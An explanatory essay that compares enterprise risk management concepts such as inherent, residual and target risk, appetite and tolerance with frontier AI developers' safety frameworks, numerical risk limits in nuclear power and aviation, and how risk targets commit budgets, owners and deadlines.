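# Risk Targets and Resource Commitments in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

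## What enterprise standards mean by inherent, residual and target risk

Enterprise risk management is the practice of identifying, judging and responding to an organisation's risks as a whole, instead of leaving each department to deal with its own. Practitioners distinguish three levels of risk. Inherent risk is the risk an activity carries before anyone acts to reduce it, residual risk is what remains once controls are working, and target risk is the level the organisation aims for. Managers compare residual risk with target risk to see how much work they still have to do.

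Many companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, publish a policy on severe risks such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks. People disagree about what such a policy should promise. Some want a numerical limit on risk. Others prefer thresholds for what a model can do combined with case-by-case judgement, published safety goals, or a commitment of specific staff, money and computing power. Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from enterprise risk management, where the main standards define the terms slightly differently.

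### The three levels

The most explicit terms come from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which is sponsored by a group of American accounting and auditing associations. CPA Exam Coach's *BAR07-21 ERM*, a revision card for trainee accountants, summarises the risk levels in COSO's current enterprise risk framework, published in 2017. Inherent risk is the risk when nobody has tried to address it. Target residual risk is the amount the organisation wants to have after acting, and actual residual risk is the amount it ends up with.

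COSO distinguishes target residual risk from actual residual risk because controls may not reduce risk as much as managers intended. According to a Shared Assessments glossary entry adapted from COSO's 2016 draft, actual residual risk should be equal to or less than the target, though in practice it is sometimes greater. Managers also use the target to design the controls, so they have to set it before they know what the controls will achieve. The target is therefore a decision, which a board can make unwisely, but it can't be inaccurate in the way that analysts' estimates of inherent risk and actual residual risk can.

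Where an organisation can put numbers on a risk, the usual measure is expected loss:

*expected loss per year = frequency (events per year) × severity (average loss per event)*

Without checks on outgoing transfers, a hypothetical payments company would expect 50 frauds a year at an average of £100,000 each, so its inherent risk is £5 million a year. Its present checks reduce that to 10 frauds at £80,000 each, a residual risk of £800,000 a year. The board has set a target risk of £300,000 a year, which is £500,000 below the residual risk.

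Multiplying the two factors loses information. A loss of £800 million once in a thousand years also averages £800,000 a year, but no sensible board would treat it like the frauds, because the single event would bankrupt the company. HM Treasury's *The Orange Book* (2004), the British government's guide to risk management, keeps frequency and severity separate for individual risks by having the organisation decide what impact it could tolerate, and how often. The guide's example risk register covers someone travelling by train to an important meeting. Missing the train is initially rated high impact and high likelihood. The traveller's control is to aim for an earlier train than the one needed, which reduces the likelihood to low but leaves the impact high. Severe weather is rated the same before and after controls, because the traveller cannot prevent it and can only plan a contingency (a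 telephone conferencing facility, due in August).

Ratings like these are easy to misuse. In *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk*, the FAIR Institute, which promotes a quantitative method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk, objects to the common habit of scoring inherent risk at 8, scoring the controls at 4, and subtracting to get a residual risk of 4. If the scores only rank risks from lower to higher, the subtraction is meaningless, since the step from 8 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 0. The gap between residual and target risk has the same weakness. A move from "high" to "medium" shows a board which direction to go but not how far, so it gives a poor idea of what closing the gap should cost.

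### Which standards name a target

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observes that the well-known risk management frameworks prescribe broadly similar steps. An organisation sets the context, identifies its risks, analyses them, judges their importance, responds, and watches for change. The frameworks differ more in what an organisation is meant to compare its risks with.

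One of COSO's comparisons, as above, is with a named target. ISO 31000, the general guideline from the International Organization for Standardization, instead uses risk criteria, for which the State of Tennessee's *Key ERM Terms & Definitions* gives the usual wording: "terms of reference against which the significance of a risk is evaluated". Criteria are a looser idea than a target, since they could include a level to aim for but could just as well consist of a ceiling or a legal requirement. Under ISO's process, an organisation that has treated a risk decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treats it further if it isn't. ISO 31073, the companion vocabulary from 2022, includes the term residual risk (the risk remaining after treatment), but neither document defines target risk or inherent risk. Causal Capital's *Inherent vs Residual Exposure* (2012) was already blaming the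 lack of a definition of inherent risk for confusion when the previous edition of ISO 31000 was current.

The Orange Book has moved away from defining inherent and residual risk and towards ISO 31000's approach. The 2004 edition has glossary entries for inherent risk, residual risk and risk appetite, but none for target risk; in its specimen register, "target" is the heading of a column of dates. The current edition, HM Treasury's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, updated in June 2025, does not define inherent, residual or target risk. Departments using it analyse a risk against common criteria, compare the result with their appetite, and decide whether "the remaining risk" after controls is acceptable. This wording is very close to ISO's, and the guide lists ISO 31000 first among its references.

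British government guidance defines a level of risk to aim for only in a supplement, the Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021). The note distinguishes an optimal risk position, the level at which an organisation aims to operate, from a tolerable one, the level at which it is willing to operate. The optimal position is in effect a target, and the note itself describes the pair as the "target and acceptable position".

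NIST's IR 8286 series, which includes the report by Quinn and colleagues, covers the cybersecurity part of the same problem. Its central tool is the risk register, a running record of known risks. An enterprise combines its registers into a risk profile for senior management. The main report has a section on responding to residual risk, and its key terms include risk appetite and risk tolerance. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) gives examples of appetite and tolerance.

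In practice, a board that uses COSO's terms has a specific term under which to state the level of risk it wants. A board that follows ISO 31000 or the current Orange Book can meet every requirement in the text by showing that the remaining risk is acceptable, without ever stating what level it would prefer.

### Target, appetite, tolerance and forecast

People often use "target" as a synonym for three other things, and each confusion changes what the organisation thinks it has to do.

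Risk appetite is the broadest of the terms. Tennessee's glossary defines it as the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to accept in order to meet its strategic objectives. An appetite covers a whole class of activity, while a target normally applies to one risk. However, Martin, an emeritus professor of accounting who summarised COSO's 2016 draft, lists target, range, ceiling and floor as sample ways of expressing an appetite, so an organisation can state its appetite as a target. The British government's definition changed twice between 2004 and 2021. In 2004 HM Treasury defined appetite as the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to accept or tolerate, which makes it a ceiling. An earlier version of the Government Finance Function's 2021 note defined it as the level of risk at which an organisation aims to operate, which makes it a target. By August 2021 appetite had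 become the name of the whole concept, which included both the optimal and tolerable positions. Readers of an appetite statement should therefore check which meaning its writer intended.

The term "risk tolerance" is even more confusing, because sources define it differently. In the COSO draft, as Martin reports it, risk tolerance is acceptable variation in performance. A delivery firm that aims to deliver 95% of parcels on time and accepts anything above 92% has a tolerance in this sense, but that tolerance doesn't specify the level of any particular risk. The Government Finance Function defined tolerance as the level of risk at which an organisation is willing to operate. Writers on AI risk use the word in much the same way, to mean the highest level of a specific risk that anyone will accept.

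A ceiling on risk can't replace a target. Suppose the payments company's board tolerates fraud losses of up to £1 million a year, and losses are now £800,000. If the board had set only that ceiling, managers could reasonably stop reducing losses. Because it has also set a target of £300,000, they know they need to reduce losses further, even though the current level is permitted.

The last confusion is with a forecast of the risk that would remain with a new control in place. An organisation has to estimate this when it weighs up the control, and HM Treasury in 2004 called it the anticipated residual risk. Suppose the payments company has paid for a new screening system that should halve frauds to five a year. Its forecast is then £400,000.

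| Level | What it is | Payments company, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Expected loss with no checks on transfers | £5 million |
| Tolerance | The most the board will accept | £1 million |
| Residual risk | Expected loss with today's checks | £800,000 |
| Forecast | Expected loss once the new system is running | £400,000 |
| Target risk | The level the board has decided to aim for | £300,000 |

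The target column should show the organisation's optimal position, which may differ from the £400,000 that the funded plans lead to. The Government Finance Function notes that most organisations already set a "target" assessment. If that figure is an aspiration with no funded work behind it, it may well be the optimal position. If it only reflects what is currently achievable, the optimum could be lower. The optimum could also be higher, in which case the organisation can stop some of the planned improvements and use the resources elsewhere.

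I think this is the most useful of these distinctions, because a forecast labeled a target can never show that resources are insufficient.

Finishing the planned work automatically closes the gap, so a company that plans this way can fall behind schedule but can't discover that its plans were too small. Companies set the money and deadlines for closing a genuine gap through budgeting.

### The dispute over inherent risk

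Practitioners argue about inherent risk more than about any of the other terms. Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method and is one of the best-known critics of inherent risk, sums up the objection in *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk*: no real organisation has ever existed without controls, so a measurement that assumes their absence is unreliable, as is any residual risk derived from it.

The FAIR Institute's post on measuring inherent risk argues that inherent risk is a poor way to rank processes, because almost any process looks high-risk if it literally has no controls. A bank might say that its treasury operation carries more inherent risk than its headquarters cafeteria, but diners could die if the cafeteria had no sanitation, food preservation or vetting of the chef. The post also describes a test, which is to ask people who use the term what no-controls state they have in mind.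 According to the post, their descriptions always include some controls, such as hiring rules or ordinary management. Without a clear starting point, nobody can say how much the controls have achieved.

In 2004, HM Treasury had defended the practice of recording inherent risk. It argued that an organisation that records only its residual risk doesn't know what its exposure will be if a control fails. The organisation also can't tell whether it is paying for too much control, since a risk that would be within appetite without controls may need no spending. A second firm might have the same £800,000 residual risk as the payments company but an inherent risk of only £900,000. Its checks would reduce its risk by £100,000 a year, compared with £4.2 million at the payments company, so an outage of the checking system would be far more serious there.

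Both sides are partly right, and the FAIR Institute's remedy largely addresses the Treasury's point. The institute redefines inherent risk as the risk that exists when key controls fail. The analyst measures the current level of risk, identifies the controls that matter most, and then repeats the analysis without them, one at a time or in groups. This reverses the usual order, because the analyst derives inherent risk from residual risk.

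Jones later looked for a way to keep the standard definition because he thought the profession would not give it up. His example is ransomware, an attack that locks an organisation out of its own data. Without backups or paper records, the business never recovers, so the loss is the company's entire value. He treats an attack within twelve months as certain if there are no preventive controls, which makes inherent risk 100% of the company's value. Jones admits that many scenarios will produce the same result, which brings the cafeteria problem back. His alternative is to add up the worst-case figures for each form of loss in a FAIR analysis. This gives more varied results but applies the "no controls" assumption less strictly.

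The redefinition seems the better choice. It directly answers the Treasury's question about control failure and shows which controls are worth their cost. It also requires the analyst to list the controls that the calculation removes. Without that list, it's hard to know what an inherent risk figure refers to.

### Frontier AI safety frameworks

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks, to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to hold back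 any model whose risk they could not keep below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records four further signatories and twelve published policies by March 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

Most of the twelve policies work similarly. The developer tests a model for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. When the model nears a level the policy defines as dangerous, the developer strengthens the safeguards on its use and the security around its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. METR found protection for weights in eleven of the policies, conditions for halting deployment in eight, and conditions for halting development in seven.

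Few of these documents need the words "inherent" and "residual" to make use of the ideas.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR quoted in March 2025, has the clearest parallel to inherent and residual risk. OpenAI gave each model a pre-mitigation score, which resembles inherent risk, and a post-mitigation score, which resembles residual risk, both on a scale from low to critical. It could deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigation, and could continue developing only models that scored high or below.

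OpenAI also used the pre-mitigation score by itself to set security requirements. A model rated high or critical before safeguards needed protection against theft, however well the safeguards worked. The reasoning is the same as in the Treasury's argument about control failure. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, so the post-mitigation score is a poor guide to the capabilities the thief gains.

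Testing a model without safeguards comes closest to measuring inherent risk as the FAIR Institute defines it, because the test removes the developer's own controls but leaves outside barriers in place, such as the police and the difficulty of laboratory work. The test measures what the model can do, so calculating an expected loss also requires estimates of how often people would misuse the model and how much harm they would cause.

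What a commitment means also depends on which level of risk it covers. The Government Finance Function advises organisations to specify whether an appetite statement applies to inherent or residual risk, because an organisation that wants to avoid inherent risk will probably have to avoid any uncertain decision. An AI developer with that appetite could hardly train a frontier model. OpenAI's deployment rule applied to residual risk, so the company could release a model with dangerous underlying abilities if safeguards lowered its risk score enough.

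METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk from these models is acceptable. The Seoul thresholds and OpenAI's scores both leave each developer to set its own maximum level of risk. OpenAI could deploy a model that scored medium after mitigation, and the deployment rule did not require the company to bring the score down to low.

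## How a risk target commits money, staff and deadlines

If OpenAI had set a target of "low" for its models' risk scores after mitigation, its managers would have had to find out how much it would cost to get from "medium" to "low" and decide whether to pay for it. Enterprise risk managers have a routine for turning a gap between current and target risk into funded work.

### From a gap to a funded plan

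Managers first measure residual risk in the same units as the target, so that they can subtract one from the other. In COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004), a volume of worked examples for an earlier version of its framework, managers generally measure residual risk the same way as inherent risk. They also tend to state the costs and benefits of each response in the units of the objective at stake.

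Next, managers compare the two levels and list possible responses. HM Treasury lets British departments give up the activity, make the event less likely, limit its consequences, share the risk through a contract, or retain it "by informed decision". They can also take more risk to pursue an opportunity. A department with a risk above its appetite should respond, but it doesn't have to reduce the risk.

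Managers then estimate the cost of each option. In one of COSO's examples, a supplier of aluminium suspension parts gets most of its revenue from a single carmaker. The carmaker revises its demand forecasts by an average of 20%, always late, so the supplier struggles to fill spare capacity with other work. The supplier wants to run its plant at 95% of capacity, and its managers consider four responses.

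| Response | Cost | Plant use | Rise in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb the late changes and find a few extra customers | $750,000 | 82% | $1.25 million |
| Leave the carmaker | $1.5 million | 97% | $1.56 million |
| Negotiate guaranteed payments | $350,000 | 99% | $0.1 million |
| Install better forecasting | $1.05 million | 98% | $3.17 million |

The managers choose the forecasting system. The 95% goal rules out absorbing the changes, so they compare the remaining options by earnings. Guaranteed payments would keep the plant busiest, but the managers expect the carmaker to push prices down by 5% in return.

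Once managers have chosen a response, they write a plan. HM Treasury lists the plan's contents, which include the expected benefits, the actions, the people accountable for approving and implementing them, the resources (with contingencies), the indicators, and the start and finish dates.

The entry for resources connects the plan to a budget. Walker and Shenkir (2018), in *Enterprise Risk Management*, suggest doing this in the annual budget review. Each business unit submits a map of its main risks with its budget, and senior managers ask which expenses go toward reducing the largest ones. If a unit has decided not to reduce a risk, the managers ask how that decision affects the unit's costs and whether its prices allow for the risk.

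Public Health Wales assigns directors and deadlines to the work of managing its strategic risks. *Board Assurance Framework* (2024), an audit by NHS Wales Audit and Assurance Services, found that the agency's register gave inherent, current and target scores for these risks, with an executive's estimate of when each score would move. For each gap in the controls, the register listed an agreed action, a responsible director and a target date, which the director could postpone only with the executive team's approval. The auditors found no problems with the action plans, but they don't list cost among the plans' contents, so the plans may not commit any money.

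While the work is under way, managers track indicators, because the event they want to prevent may be too rare to observe. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, and a key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works. A company worried about data breaches might count servers with known security flaws as a risk indicator. It could also stage simulated attacks and use the number its staff catch as a control indicator.

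If the date passes and the risk is still above target, someone more senior has to decide what to do. Walker and Shenkir describe a non-profit organisation where any risk above a set level automatically goes to the board, and the division manager who owns it must write an action plan. Similarly, the Australian National Audit Office writes in *Risk Management* that its executives can add controls to bring any of its own risks that exceed tolerance back to an acceptable level. HM Treasury gives boards more freedom. After reviewing a risk report, a board can change its strategy or risk appetite, as well as move resources or improve controls.

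### How far the standards oblige anyone to spend

Under HM Treasury's guide, the accounting officer, the senior official answerable for a department's spending, should ensure that risk management has appropriate resources, including people and skills. Plans should state the resources they need. But both clauses belong to the guide's supporting principles, which are advisory. The mandatory principles require departments to select and carry out treatments that "manage risks to an acceptable level", but don't mention a budget. Departments can deviate even from these principles if they explain why in their annual governance statement.

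In practice, then, a gap obliges a department to make a decision, and money follows only if it decides to close the gap.

According to HM Treasury's guide, the case for a risk treatment should take account of the organisation's obligations, commitments and stakeholders' views, as well as economics. A department asking for money can therefore defend a control that costs more than the losses it prevents.

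The Government Finance Function's Risk Appetite Guidance Note, which distinguished optimal from tolerable risk, is no longer public. On 29 July 2026, officials removed it and three other supplements from the web page for HM Treasury's *Orange Book*, saying they were out of date. The distinction may still appear in guidance on the government's internal network.

### A target that overrides a cost comparison

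Suppose a data breach would cost a company $20 million. The company would expect 0.4 breaches a year without controls and expects 0.1 with its present ones, so the controls reduce its expected loss from $8 million a year to $2 million. The security team proposes adding hardware keys for staff logins, at $0.3 million a year, and round-the-clock monitoring, at $0.6 million a year. Each would halve the expected number of breaches, whether or not the company buys the other.

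| Controls added | Breaches per year | Cost of controls | Expected loss | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | $0 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Login keys only | 0.05 | $0.3 million | $1.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Monitoring only | 0.05 | $0.6 million | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Both | 0.025 | $0.9 million | $0.5 million | $1.4 million |

A company that wants the lowest total cost buys only the login keys, because adding monitoring would cost another $0.6 million and prevent only $0.5 million of losses. The team has to compare combinations of measures to find this. If it judged each measure in turn, starting with monitoring, it would buy monitoring ($0.6 million to prevent $1 million of losses) and then the keys as well ($0.3 million to prevent another $0.5 million).

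If the board sets a target of $0.5 million a year, the company needs both controls. The second control adds $0.6 million a year to the security budget, and a cost comparison would reject it because it leaves the company $0.1 million a year worse off on paper. A target of $1.5 million would not change the budget, because the login keys alone would meet it and the company would buy them anyway. For a company that already minimises its costs, a target changes the budget only if it is below $1 million, the expected loss under the cheapest package.

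A board might want this because the $20 million may cover only the company's own losses. Monitoring prevents 0.025 breaches a year, or one every forty years, so it pays for itself if a breach costs $24 million or more ($0.6 million ÷ 0.025). By setting the target at $0.5 million, the board is acting as if a breach costs at least that much. Harm to customers, or the chance that a single large loss would ruin the company, could easily justify the extra $4 million. For a frontier AI developer, the difference between its own losses and the total harm could be enormous, since nearly all the harm from a biological attack would fall on people outside the company.

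The same calculation can show that a target is too strict. If the directors don't believe preventing a breach is worth $24 million, they should loosen the target and spend the $0.6 million on a risk where it would prevent more harm.

With the target in place, the company can write its plan. The head of security is responsible for closing the gap of $1.5 million. The login keys are due by the end of March and the monitoring by the end of September. The budget includes $0.9 million a year for both, some of it for extra analysts. On 30 September the team estimates the risk again. It may find that the keys and the monitoring stop many of the same attacks and together reduce the expected loss only to $0.8 million. The head of security must then bring the remaining $0.3 million gap to the board, which can fund another control or sign a record accepting the excess until a stated date.

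The team has to base its September estimate mostly on control indicators, such as how many simulated attacks the analysts catch, because three years without a breach would be weak evidence that the plan had worked. At 0.1 breaches a year, the company has about a 74% chance of going three years without one. With both controls working as planned, the chance is about 93%.

### How targets fail to commit anything

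A board can set a target without committing any resources, most easily by setting it at the present level of risk. If the breach risk is already $2 million and the target is also $2 million, the target doesn't require any new control. An auditor who looks for overdue actions won't notice anything wrong, because there are no actions. A target at the present level can be reasonable if every further control costs too much, but the board should first cost the options and record why it rejected them.

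Some risk registers have no target. An internal audit at the Cairngorms National Park Authority in Scotland recommended adding current and target scores to the template for its strategic risk register.

Boards can also move a target when they are about to miss it. If the directors raise the breach target from $0.5 million to $1 million in September, the login keys alone are enough to meet it and the company saves $0.6 million a year. Sometimes a board should revise a target, for example because the price of monitoring has doubled. To help distinguish a justified change from an attempt to avoid a miss, the company can keep the old target in the register beside the new one, with the reason for the change and the approver's name. Public Health Wales has a similar safeguard, in that its directors can't extend their own deadlines.

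Targets without owners or money are common, at least in public bodies, whose audits are easiest to find. NHS Wales Audit and Assurance Services' *Risk Management & Board Assurance Framework* (2024) reports that Cardiff and Vale University Health Board, which runs hospitals and other health services in south Wales, had around 70 risk registers on spreadsheets. Some risks were assigned to "management" or to several clinical leads at once, and others had no owner. Some actions to reduce risks also had no owner, and several review dates had long passed. Risks scoring 20 or more were supposed to go on the corporate register, but the health board had no defined procedure for moving them there, so they could wait until an official collected the registers before the next board meeting.

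Many of the risks on the clinical divisions' registers came from building structure or obsolete, expensive equipment, which the divisions could not control. The person named as the owner of a risk from an old scanner can't bring that risk down to its target if they can't replace the scanner.

Audits elsewhere describe similar problems. The Office of the Auditor General of Ottawa's *Audit of Enterprise Risk Management* found that the city's framework did not set out what risk owners had to do to carry out their plans and report on them. The Government of Canada's *Audit of Risk Management Practices* (2023) reported that management in one federal organisation had not clearly delegated ownership of corporate risks and had no way to measure whether its mitigation worked. Auditors of Halifax Regional Municipality raised concerns that information for councillors suggested treatment plans were in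 place, and wanted such reports checked thoroughly for accuracy.

New South Wales agencies had set no deadlines for bringing their cyber risks within their own risk appetites, even though most of those in one audit had assessed the risks as above that level, according to iTnews' *No deadlines set for NSW agencies to resolve heightened cyber risks*. As of June 2023, none of the audited agencies had reached its target maturity level on the Essential Eight, an Australian set of baseline cyber defences.

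A plan with actions and dates can still fail to reduce the risk. The most direct evidence comes from Swansea Bay University Health Board's *Risk Management & Board Assurance Framework* (2025), an internal audit of a risk register that uses target risk. Of the register's 75 actions, 62 were either complete or not yet due, but 55% of the risks still had their original score, and only 22% had changed score in the past year. Risks had been on the register for over five years on average, and the oldest dated from April 2012. The auditors questioned whether the actions were effective.

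These figures probably overstate the failure. If risks leave the register once they reach an acceptable level, a snapshot will mostly show those that are hard to reduce, and the auditors accept that some causes may be outside the health board's control. The auditors also describe target risk as another way of expressing how much risk the health board will tolerate, so the scores may never have been levels to aim for. Still, a count of finished actions gave the directors little idea of whether they were getting closer to their targets. Recording how much each action was meant to reduce the score would have helped.

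### Why a colour makes a weak target

A heat map, or risk matrix, is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Managers place each risk in a cell coloured green, yellow or red. Walker and Shenkir like these maps because senior managers can see how different divisions rate the same risk and discuss the disagreements. That is a sensible use, but the colours work much less well as targets.

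One of Walker and Shenkir's maps has five bands for severity and five for likelihood. The highest severity band covers losses above $15 million, and the lowest likelihood band covers events with less than a 10% chance of happening within a year. The company in the breach example has about a 9.5% chance of at least one breach a year, so its risk starts in the cell where these two bands meet. Buying the login keys and the monitoring would cut that chance to about 2.5% and the expected loss by $1.5 million a year, but the risk would stay in the same cell. A colour target would therefore give the board no reason to buy either control, and the head of security would have no progress to report.

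Near the edge of a band, a trivial improvement can change the rating. A $12 million loss with a 31% chance moves down a likelihood band when the chance falls to 29%, although the expected loss falls by only $0.24 million. Managers who have to turn red cells yellow will get the quickest results from risks near an edge.

Many organisations also number the severity and likelihood bands from 1 to 5 and rank each risk by multiplying its two scores. The breach scores 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, giving 5. A $6 million loss with a 12% annual chance scores 3 and 2, giving 6, so it ranks above the breach, even though its expected loss is $0.72 million a year and the breach's is $2 million. The FAIR Institute objects to subtracting scores that only rank risks, and the same objection applies to multiplying them.

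The Cardiff auditors noted that each score is the subjective opinion of the person who records the risk, and that departments can score inconsistently. The health board in effect moderates scores of 20 or more, because those risks go to the corporate register. Below that level, an owner could close the gap to the target just by giving the risk a lower score.

The main argument for a matrix is that it doesn't require data the organisation lacks. If the figure of 0.1 breaches a year is a guess, a target of $0.5 million looks more precise than it is. But instead of using a colour-coded matrix, the board can set a target for the controls, for example that analysts catch nine out of ten simulated attacks by 30 September. The directors wouldn't know from this how much risk remains, but the company could estimate the cost of meeting the target, make someone responsible for it, and check on 30 September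 whether they had met it.

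## The case for a stated numerical limit on risk

If a board wants its analysts to catch nine out of ten simulated attacks, it should be able to explain why it chose nine. One possible reason is that the directors first decided how much harm they would accept, and catching nine keeps the company within that limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers work in this order. A developer would first state the highest probability it will accept of a given amount of harm, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. It would then work out how strong its safeguards must be at each level of capability its models reach. Most of the paper's contributors work at SaferAI, an organisation that also rates developers' safety policies.

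### Why begin with harm

A model's score on a test of hacking skill doesn't show how many criminals will use the model or how well hospitals and banks can defend themselves. A limit stated in deaths or dollars accounts for these factors because it refers to the harm itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider this the main advantage of such limits, although they would rely on them less than Campos and colleagues would. Capability thresholds can trigger expensive safeguards for abilities that turn out to be harmless, or miss dangerous ones.

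A common unit also lets a developer compare different dangers. Suppose a developer sets one capability threshold for biology and another for hacking. Analysts later estimate that a model just below the biology threshold adds 50 expected deaths a year, while one just below the hacking threshold adds two. The developer has probably been spending too little on biological safeguards. Koessler and colleagues concede that it could learn this from the estimates alone, whether or not it had set a limit.

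A published limit matters more when the estimated risk is higher than the developer hoped. Once a developer has trained a model, it has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable, however high it is. If the estimate exceeds a limit the developer has already published, the developer has to reduce the risk, delay the model or openly change the limit. A limit also makes it harder to let risk rise gradually. If a company without one approves each model because it is only 10% riskier than the last, then after ten such approvals, none of which looked reckless, its risk will be about 2.6 times as high.

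Finally, a limit on harm lets developers choose their safeguards. If a regulator prescribes particular filters or security measures, they may be obsolete within a year or two, whereas a developer that has to meet a limit can look for cheaper or better methods. The disadvantage, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, is that the regulator has to check each developer's risk estimate and may need to produce its own.

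### The limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators already use numerical limits for accidents that are rare and potentially disastrous.

| Event | Limit | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a US reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Large radioactive release from a US reactor | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
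| Death of a member of the public from a UK nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| A failure that prevents a US aircraft from flying and landing safely | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Federal Aviation Administration |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its safety goals on the risks people already face. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. If the risk from other accidents is 1 in 2,000 a year, the plant may add at most 1 in 2 million. A similar goal limits the risk of cancer death from the plant to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

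The two reactor limits in the table come from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with four regulated industries and says American operators must demonstrate that they meet both limits. The NRC describes its safety goals as less binding. It says the policy statement containing them "was not a regulation", although the statement influenced regulatory actions, mainly through the guidelines for deciding whether existing plants must make safety improvements. According to the NRC (1998), the commissioners told staff in 1990 to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough". The goals therefore helped the regulator decide when to demand more spending on safety.

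British regulators use two risk levels. Between them, an operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Under this rule, the company in the data breach example would probably have had to buy the $0.6 million monitoring that it rejected for preventing only $0.5 million of losses. ALARP therefore keeps operators spending after they have met the upper limit. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the rule vague and blame it for excessive caution. Behrens and Özcan add that numerical thresholds play a smaller part in British nuclear regulation than in American. Operators submit a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe, and the regulator judges each one individually.

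Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, though people often take it as the limit for all such accidents. Campos and colleagues, for example, describe it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, equal to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall objective is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, or about 1,142 years of continuous flight, from all of an aircraft's systems. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour.

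With this correction, aviation is less strict than Campos and colleagues suggest, but it is a better precedent for their method. Aviation authorities set a limit on total risk and divide it among the ways an aircraft can fail, and engineers design each system to stay within its share.

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), which both AI papers cite for the figure, is an advisory circular on how to design systems so that catastrophic failures are "extremely improbable". Manufacturers don't have to follow its methods exactly. The draft of a later revision, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2022), describes its methods as acceptable means of complying with the underlying federal rule, "but not the only means".

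These industries combine numerical limits with outside oversight. Behrens and Özcan describe nuclear regulators that issue licences, inspect plants and require operators to update their safety analyses. An AI developer that publishes a limit without a comparable outside check has adopted only part of this precedent.

### From a limit to a required safeguard

Campos and colleagues prefer that a developer state its limit as a probability and an amount of harm over a period of time. Where the harm is difficult to quantify, they would let the developer describe a scenario and limit its probability instead. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Taken literally, this would allow one such event every ten years for each developer, so a numerical limit is not necessarily strict.

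The developer then models the paths to harm. Nuclear and aviation engineers work forwards from an initial fault to its possible consequences, and backwards from an accident to its possible causes. For AI, analysts would divide a scenario such as a ransomware attack into steps and estimate the probability of each. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. The experts might say which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. A test built from such tasks would have a known connection to real harm, which most AI benchmarks lack.

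The developer uses this model to derive pairs of indicators. Each pair matches a level of a key risk indicator, usually a capability score, with the level of a key control indicator needed to stay within the limit. Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional pair for cyberattacks. If an AI model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect its weights against theft to security level 3. This is meant to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

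They don't give the probabilities behind the pair, but invented ones show how the calculation could work. Suppose the damage can happen only if a criminal group steals the weights. Experts estimate that if a group stole a model that scores 60%, it would have a 20% chance of causing damage on this scale. The developer has to keep the annual chance of theft below 5%, because 5% × 20% = 1%. If level 3 security just achieves this, it is the minimum the developer needs. The next model scores 80%, and the experts raise their estimate from 20% to 50%. The chance of theft now has to be below 2%, so level 3 is no longer enough.

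Once the developer has fixed the limit and the capability level, it can calculate the safeguards it needs. If it can't improve its safeguards, it can instead calculate the highest capability level the limit allows. Campos and colleagues expect developers to do the second calculation more often, since few safeguards exist for the most serious risks. A company that can reduce the chance of theft below 5% but not below 2% could have the 60% model, but would have to put the 80% model on hold until its security improved.

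The board can also use the calculation in budgeting. If reducing the chance of theft from 5% to 2% would cost $80 million, that sum is part of the cost of building the 80% model. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run. A developer can forecast a model's abilities from the computing power it plans to use, and start on security that takes a long time to build. The developer would record the inherent risk, the residual risk and an action plan in a risk register, along with the people responsible, the timeline and the resources.

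A criminal could also cause harm by using the model through an ordinary account, which better protection for the weights would not prevent. Campos and colleagues therefore treat the limit as a budget that the developer divides among different risks. If the company in the example reserved half of its 1% for misuse by customers, the 60% model would need a chance of theft below 2.5%. The company would also need a control indicator for misuse, such as how often users get past the model's refusals. If a model might cause harm without a malicious user, the company would need evidence that it won't. Campos and colleagues say that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that provides strong assurance of this.

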